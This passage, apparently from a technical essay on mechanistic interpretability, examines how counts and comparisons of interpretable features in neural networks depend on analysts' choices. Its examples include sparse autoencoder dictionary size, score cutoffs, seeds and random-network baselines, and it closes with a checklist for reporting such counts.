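Parameter decomposition is a stronger reply because its components add up to the network's own weights and pass through the same nonlinear functions. Bushnaq and colleagues consider an extreme case in which an analyst invents a separate component for every text and makes it reproduce the output on that text. This would fit all the texts perfectly but amount to a lookup table. They exclude it by requiring that unimportant components be removable in any combination. The components for other texts would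 break this rule, because they would disturb the output when switched back on. The rule also lets an analyst combine explanations of separate texts into one that holds for all of them.

Analysts still have to choose how strictly to apply the rule. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the altered model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original's. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces are essential to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a thorough enough search can exploit random interference from parts the network isn't really using. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals an analyst might realistically want to make. They also have no general measure of how simple a piece is, and don't claim that their penalties are the best.

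### Training networks with readable units

A researcher can avoid choosing a map by training a network whose neurons are already interpretable. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025). Their training method forces most weights to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Rotating a layer would make most of those zero weights nonzero, so the neuron axes have a special role even where no activation function gives them one.

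The researchers then removed every part that a model didn't need for certain simple tasks. The small circuits that remained often had neurons and connections with a clear meaning.

At a given size, models with fewer nonzero weights were easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Interpreting a sparse model also doesn't identify the units of an ordinary dense model trained on the same text, which may compute its answers differently. The researchers had only preliminary results from using sparse models to explain existing dense ones.

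## Counting interpretable features and comparing networks

More than one set of units can pass even strict tests of what a network computes. A count of a network's interpretable features is therefore a count for one decomposition, though researchers rarely say so. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has such a count in its title, and a reader could easily mistake the number for a property of the model.

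### One layer, several counts

The worked example in the table uses Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, which have 32,768 latents each. Two of the SAEs shared 42% of their latents, and about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. A quarter of the explanations had a detection score above 0.8, and three quarters above 0.62. The totals in the table are calculated from these percentages and do not appear in the paper.

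| What is counted | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in one run that score above 0.8 | 0.25 × 32,768 | about 8,200 |
| Latents in one run that score above 0.62 | 0.75 × 32,768 | about 24,600 |
| Distinct latents in two runs | (2 − 0.42) × 32,768 | about 51,800 |
| Latents that appear in only one of nine runs | 9 × 0.35 × 32,768 | about 103,000 |

Lowering the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.62 triples the count for a single dictionary. The totals for several runs include every latent, whether or not anyone can describe it, so they are not counts of interpretable features. Two runs would contain about 8,200 distinct interpretable latents if every latent above 0.8 had an equally good counterpart in the other run, and about 16,400 if none did.

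The nine runs contain more than 103,000 distinct latents, because that figure excludes latents shared between runs. The shared latents add about 21,300 if each appears in all nine runs and about 95,800 if each appears in only two, so the total is between roughly 124,500 and 199,000.

It is tempting to use the overlap between runs to estimate how many features there are altogether. Biologists do this with animals, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If the groups contain n₁ and n₂ animals and n₁₂ of the second group have tags, the population is roughly

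N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ n₁₂

With two dictionaries as the two catches, this gives 32,768 ÷ 0.42, or about 78,000 features. But the nine runs already contain at least 124,500 distinct latents. The method fails here because it assumes that every member of the population is equally easy to catch. If every latent had the same 42% chance of turning up in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight others, but 35% are. The formula also treats every latent as a real feature, and if spare latents can end up pointing almost anywhere, there is no fixed population to estimate.

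### Which latents pass the cutoff

The number of latents that score above a cutoff also depends on how many passages the judge sees for each one. Suppose the judge has a 72% chance of being right on each passage, for every latent in a dictionary. With 200 passages per latent, fewer than 1% of the latents would score above 0.8 by luck. About 20% would score that high with the 14 passages per latent that *SAEBench* uses.

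van der Ben and colleagues found that average scores can be stable when the scores of individual latents are not. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But when they drew new example passages from the same collection, the ten highest-scoring latents overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Two teams could therefore agree on the number of interpretable latents and disagree about which ones they are.

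The text also affects how many latents an analyst can score. Of 300 latents that van der Ben and colleagues sampled, 258 were active in their passages from the Pile, a large general text collection, but only 215 in their passages from Wikipedia. Requiring exactly ten active passages per latent cut the number they could score on Apertus-8B, their larger model, by 51%.

### What to hold fixed between two networks

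An analyst comparing two networks must also choose how to match their dictionaries, because the networks' layers usually differ in width. There are several ways to do this, and each is fair only under some assumption about the networks.

| Held fixed | What can still differ | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | Latents per dimension, reconstruction error | Both layers have about the same number of features |
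| Latents per dimension | Dictionary size, reconstruction error | The number of features grows in proportion to the layer's width |
| Active latents per token | Reconstruction error | About the same number of features is present at a time in both |
| Reconstruction error | Dictionary size or sparsity, whichever the analyst adjusts | What the SAE leaves out matters equally in both |

The analyst's choice of decomposition can reverse the ranking of two networks by interpretability. In an invented example, network A has a layer with 1,000 dimensions and network B has one with 4,000. An analyst trains two sparse autoencoders on each layer, each with 40 active latents per token, and counts a latent as interpretable if it scores above 0.8.

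| Network | Latents | Latents per dimension | Interpretable latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 8 | 2,400 (30%) | 80% |
| A | 32,000 | 32 | 12,800 (40%) | 88% |
| B | 8,000 | 2 | 2,000 (25%) | 70% |
| B | 32,000 | 8 | 11,200 (35%) | 80% |

At the same dictionary size, A is more interpretable, by 30% to 25% with the small dictionaries and by 40% to 35% with the large ones. If the analyst instead uses eight latents per dimension, A's small dictionary competes with B's large one, and B wins by 35% to 30%. Matching the variance explained at 80% selects the same pair, so B wins again. (The analyst could also match it by allowing B's small dictionary more active latents, and that comparison might go either way.)

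The ranking reverses because a larger dictionary has a larger interpretable share in both networks. Real SAEs in *SAEBench* show a similar pattern. Average explanation scores generally rose for every design as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, even though absorption got worse in most designs. All of these SAEs trained on the same amount of data, so the larger ones also used more compute. Fixing the number of latents per dimension gives the wider network a larger dictionary, and therefore an advantage that may have nothing to do with what the network has learned.

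### Comparisons on native units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, avoided choosing a dictionary by scoring the networks' own units. They sampled 84 units from each of nine image models, ranging from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). For each unit, people saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. They were right about 80% of the time for every model, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest.

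Scoring native units is also a choice of decomposition. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes features line up with single units. Their result is good evidence that larger models don't have more readable units, but such models could still have clearer features along other directions. They picked a layer at random before picking a unit from it, so that layers with many units wouldn't dominate. An average over all units would give those layers more weight.

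The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking even when the units stay the same. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated this test on two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range. Those images carry almost no information about the unit, so people should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, probably because they could rule out an answer by looking at the weakly activating images. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead, by about 26 points to 23.

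Counts and shares can also point in opposite directions. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran the same inputs through two independently trained models and looked for pairs of MLP neurons that were each other's closest match. They did this for language models with up to 30 billion parameters and found that

number of matched neurons = c × (total neurons)^α

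with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many matched ones, but their share falls by almost four fifths. The matched neurons also became more selective with scale. Someone who wants a long list of readable neurons would prefer the larger model, while someone who wants to understand most of a model's neurons would prefer the smaller one. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend, so the growth does not come from the matching procedure alone.

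A result is more convincing if it holds under more than one convention. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the neurons of a transformer trained to be sparse with those of ordinary dense transformers. The sparse model's average explanation score was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same validation loss and 0.667 for a dense model with the same width. The sparse model therefore scored higher under both conventions. All of these scores are for neurons, though, so the dense models might do better on SAE latents.

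### Comparisons on SAE latents

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that most scaling studies of SAEs enlarge the dictionary on a fixed model, which doesn't show how a model's interpretability changes as the model grows. Studies that enlarge the network and the dictionary together have trouble separating the two effects. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues kept the number of latents per dimension constant, so the largest Pythia model's dictionary had eight times as many latents as the smallest model's. The larger dictionaries may explain why scores rose with model size even in random networks.

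Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers, also at a fixed ratio (ten latents per dimension, with k = 38). Five of the layers have the same width, so the fixed ratio gave them the same dictionary size of 7,680 latents. ViT-S had 3,840. In the main test, people saw where a latent was active in several images and then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new one. A score of 50 is chance.

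| Model | Training | Median click score | Variance explained | Latents with a counterpart in a second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 72% | 80% |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 71% | 65% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 73% | 50% |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 82% | 51% |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 90% | 77% |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 80% | 84% |

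Colin and colleagues conclude that the four general-purpose models are less interpretable than ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labelled images. To check how much this depends on the seed, they trained a second SAE for each model and kept only the latents from the first that had a counterpart in the second with a similarity above 0.5. No score changed by more than about three points, and only CLIP and DINOv3 swapped ranks. The check is useful, but it tests a subset of the first SAE's latents rather than all of the second's.

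They also argue that reconstruction doesn't explain the ranking, since ViT-S and ViT-B have almost the same variance explained but their scores differ by nearly six points. This shows that reconstruction isn't the only factor, but the three SAEs that explain the least variance also have the three highest scores. With six models, this could be a coincidence. Testing whether reconstruction affects the ranking would require retraining the SAEs to equal reconstruction error and scoring them again.

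### Summaries that depend less on the choice

An analyst can limit the count to latents that **recur across seeds**, which gives about 13,800 for two runs in the worked example. This removes most of the chance variation in a single run, but the number still depends on the similarity cutoff and on how many runs a latent must appear in. It also grows with dictionary size, as it did for Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's Gemini SAEs. Sparsity matters too, and Song and colleagues warn that setting k too high can make latents unstable even when reconstruction looks acceptable. The count leaves out rare features that each run has only a small chance of finding. If every run puts 16 closely spaced latents around the circle of days, the count includes all 16.

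Analysts who report a curve over dictionary sizes don't have to defend one size. *ELROND* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, gives such a curve for SAEs trained on 50,000 gradients for the concept "monster". With k fixed at 32, the number of latents that were ever active rose from 1,497 in a dictionary of 2,048 to 9,228 in a dictionary of 65,536. Each doubling of the dictionary added between 41% and 49% more active latents, so the curve gives no sign of a final number, even though the share of latents in use fell from 73% to 14%. In Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model, by contrast, the number of weight pieces in use hardly changed with the number available. A flat curve like this is better evidence of a definite number, though only for the sparsity, data and training method used to produce it.

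**The best score in a stated class** lets the analyst choose the best decomposition for each network from the same class. In the invented example, the class might be all SAEs with at most 32,000 latents and 40 active at a time. If no SAE in that class does better than the four in the table, A would win by 40% to 35%. The analyst should put the same search effort into both networks and score the selected SAEs on new text. The class also needs a limit on reconstruction error. Without one, an SAE for the toy layer whose only live latent is for cats would score a perfect 1.0 despite failing to represent cars.

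**Subtracting a random network's share** can remove some of the advantage of a larger dictionary. Suppose that SAEs with eight latents per dimension have interpretable shares of 24% on a random version of A and 33% on a random version of B. A's trained network, at 30%, is then 6 points above its baseline, while B's, at 35%, is 2 points above, so A is ahead again. This comparison assumes that the two random networks are equally suitable baselines and that a one-point gain means the same starting from 24% as from 33%. Heap and colleagues recommend running such baselines routinely.

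### What others need in order to check a count

van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for explanation scores. It covers the text collection, how the analyst chose the example passages and how many times, the explainer model and its version, and at least one measure of stability. For stability, they suggest scoring the same latents again with new passages and computing

ICC = variance between latents ÷ (variance between latents + variance within latents)

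where the variance within latents is how much a latent's score changes from one draw to the next. They treat a value below 0.5 as unreliable. Even detection reached only 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B when they changed the passages.

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers also report the shares of dead and near-duplicate latents and the stability across seeds. They warn that the difference between two SAE designs may be smaller than the difference between two seeds of the same design, and the same could be true of two networks.

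For a count of interpretable features, an analyst should therefore state at least:

- the network, the layer and the text that the SAE trained on
- the SAE's design, dictionary size, number of live latents, sparsity and reconstruction error
- the explainer, the scorer, the number of passages per latent and the text they came from
- the cutoff, the full distribution of scores, and how many latents the analyst couldn't score
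- how many latents recur with another seed, at what similarity, and under which matching rule
- the result of the same procedure on a random network
- for a comparison, what was held fixed, and the result under at least one other convention

The first count in the worked example would then begin: "Of the 32,768 latents in one TopK SAE, trained on 8 billion tokens at one MLP output of Pythia-160M, about 8,200 have a detection score above 0.8 on 100 active and 100 inactive passages." This is much longer than "the model has 8,200 interpretable features", but another team could use it to repeat the measurement. If the analyst also releases the SAE and every latent's score, other researchers can apply a different cutoff without training anything.
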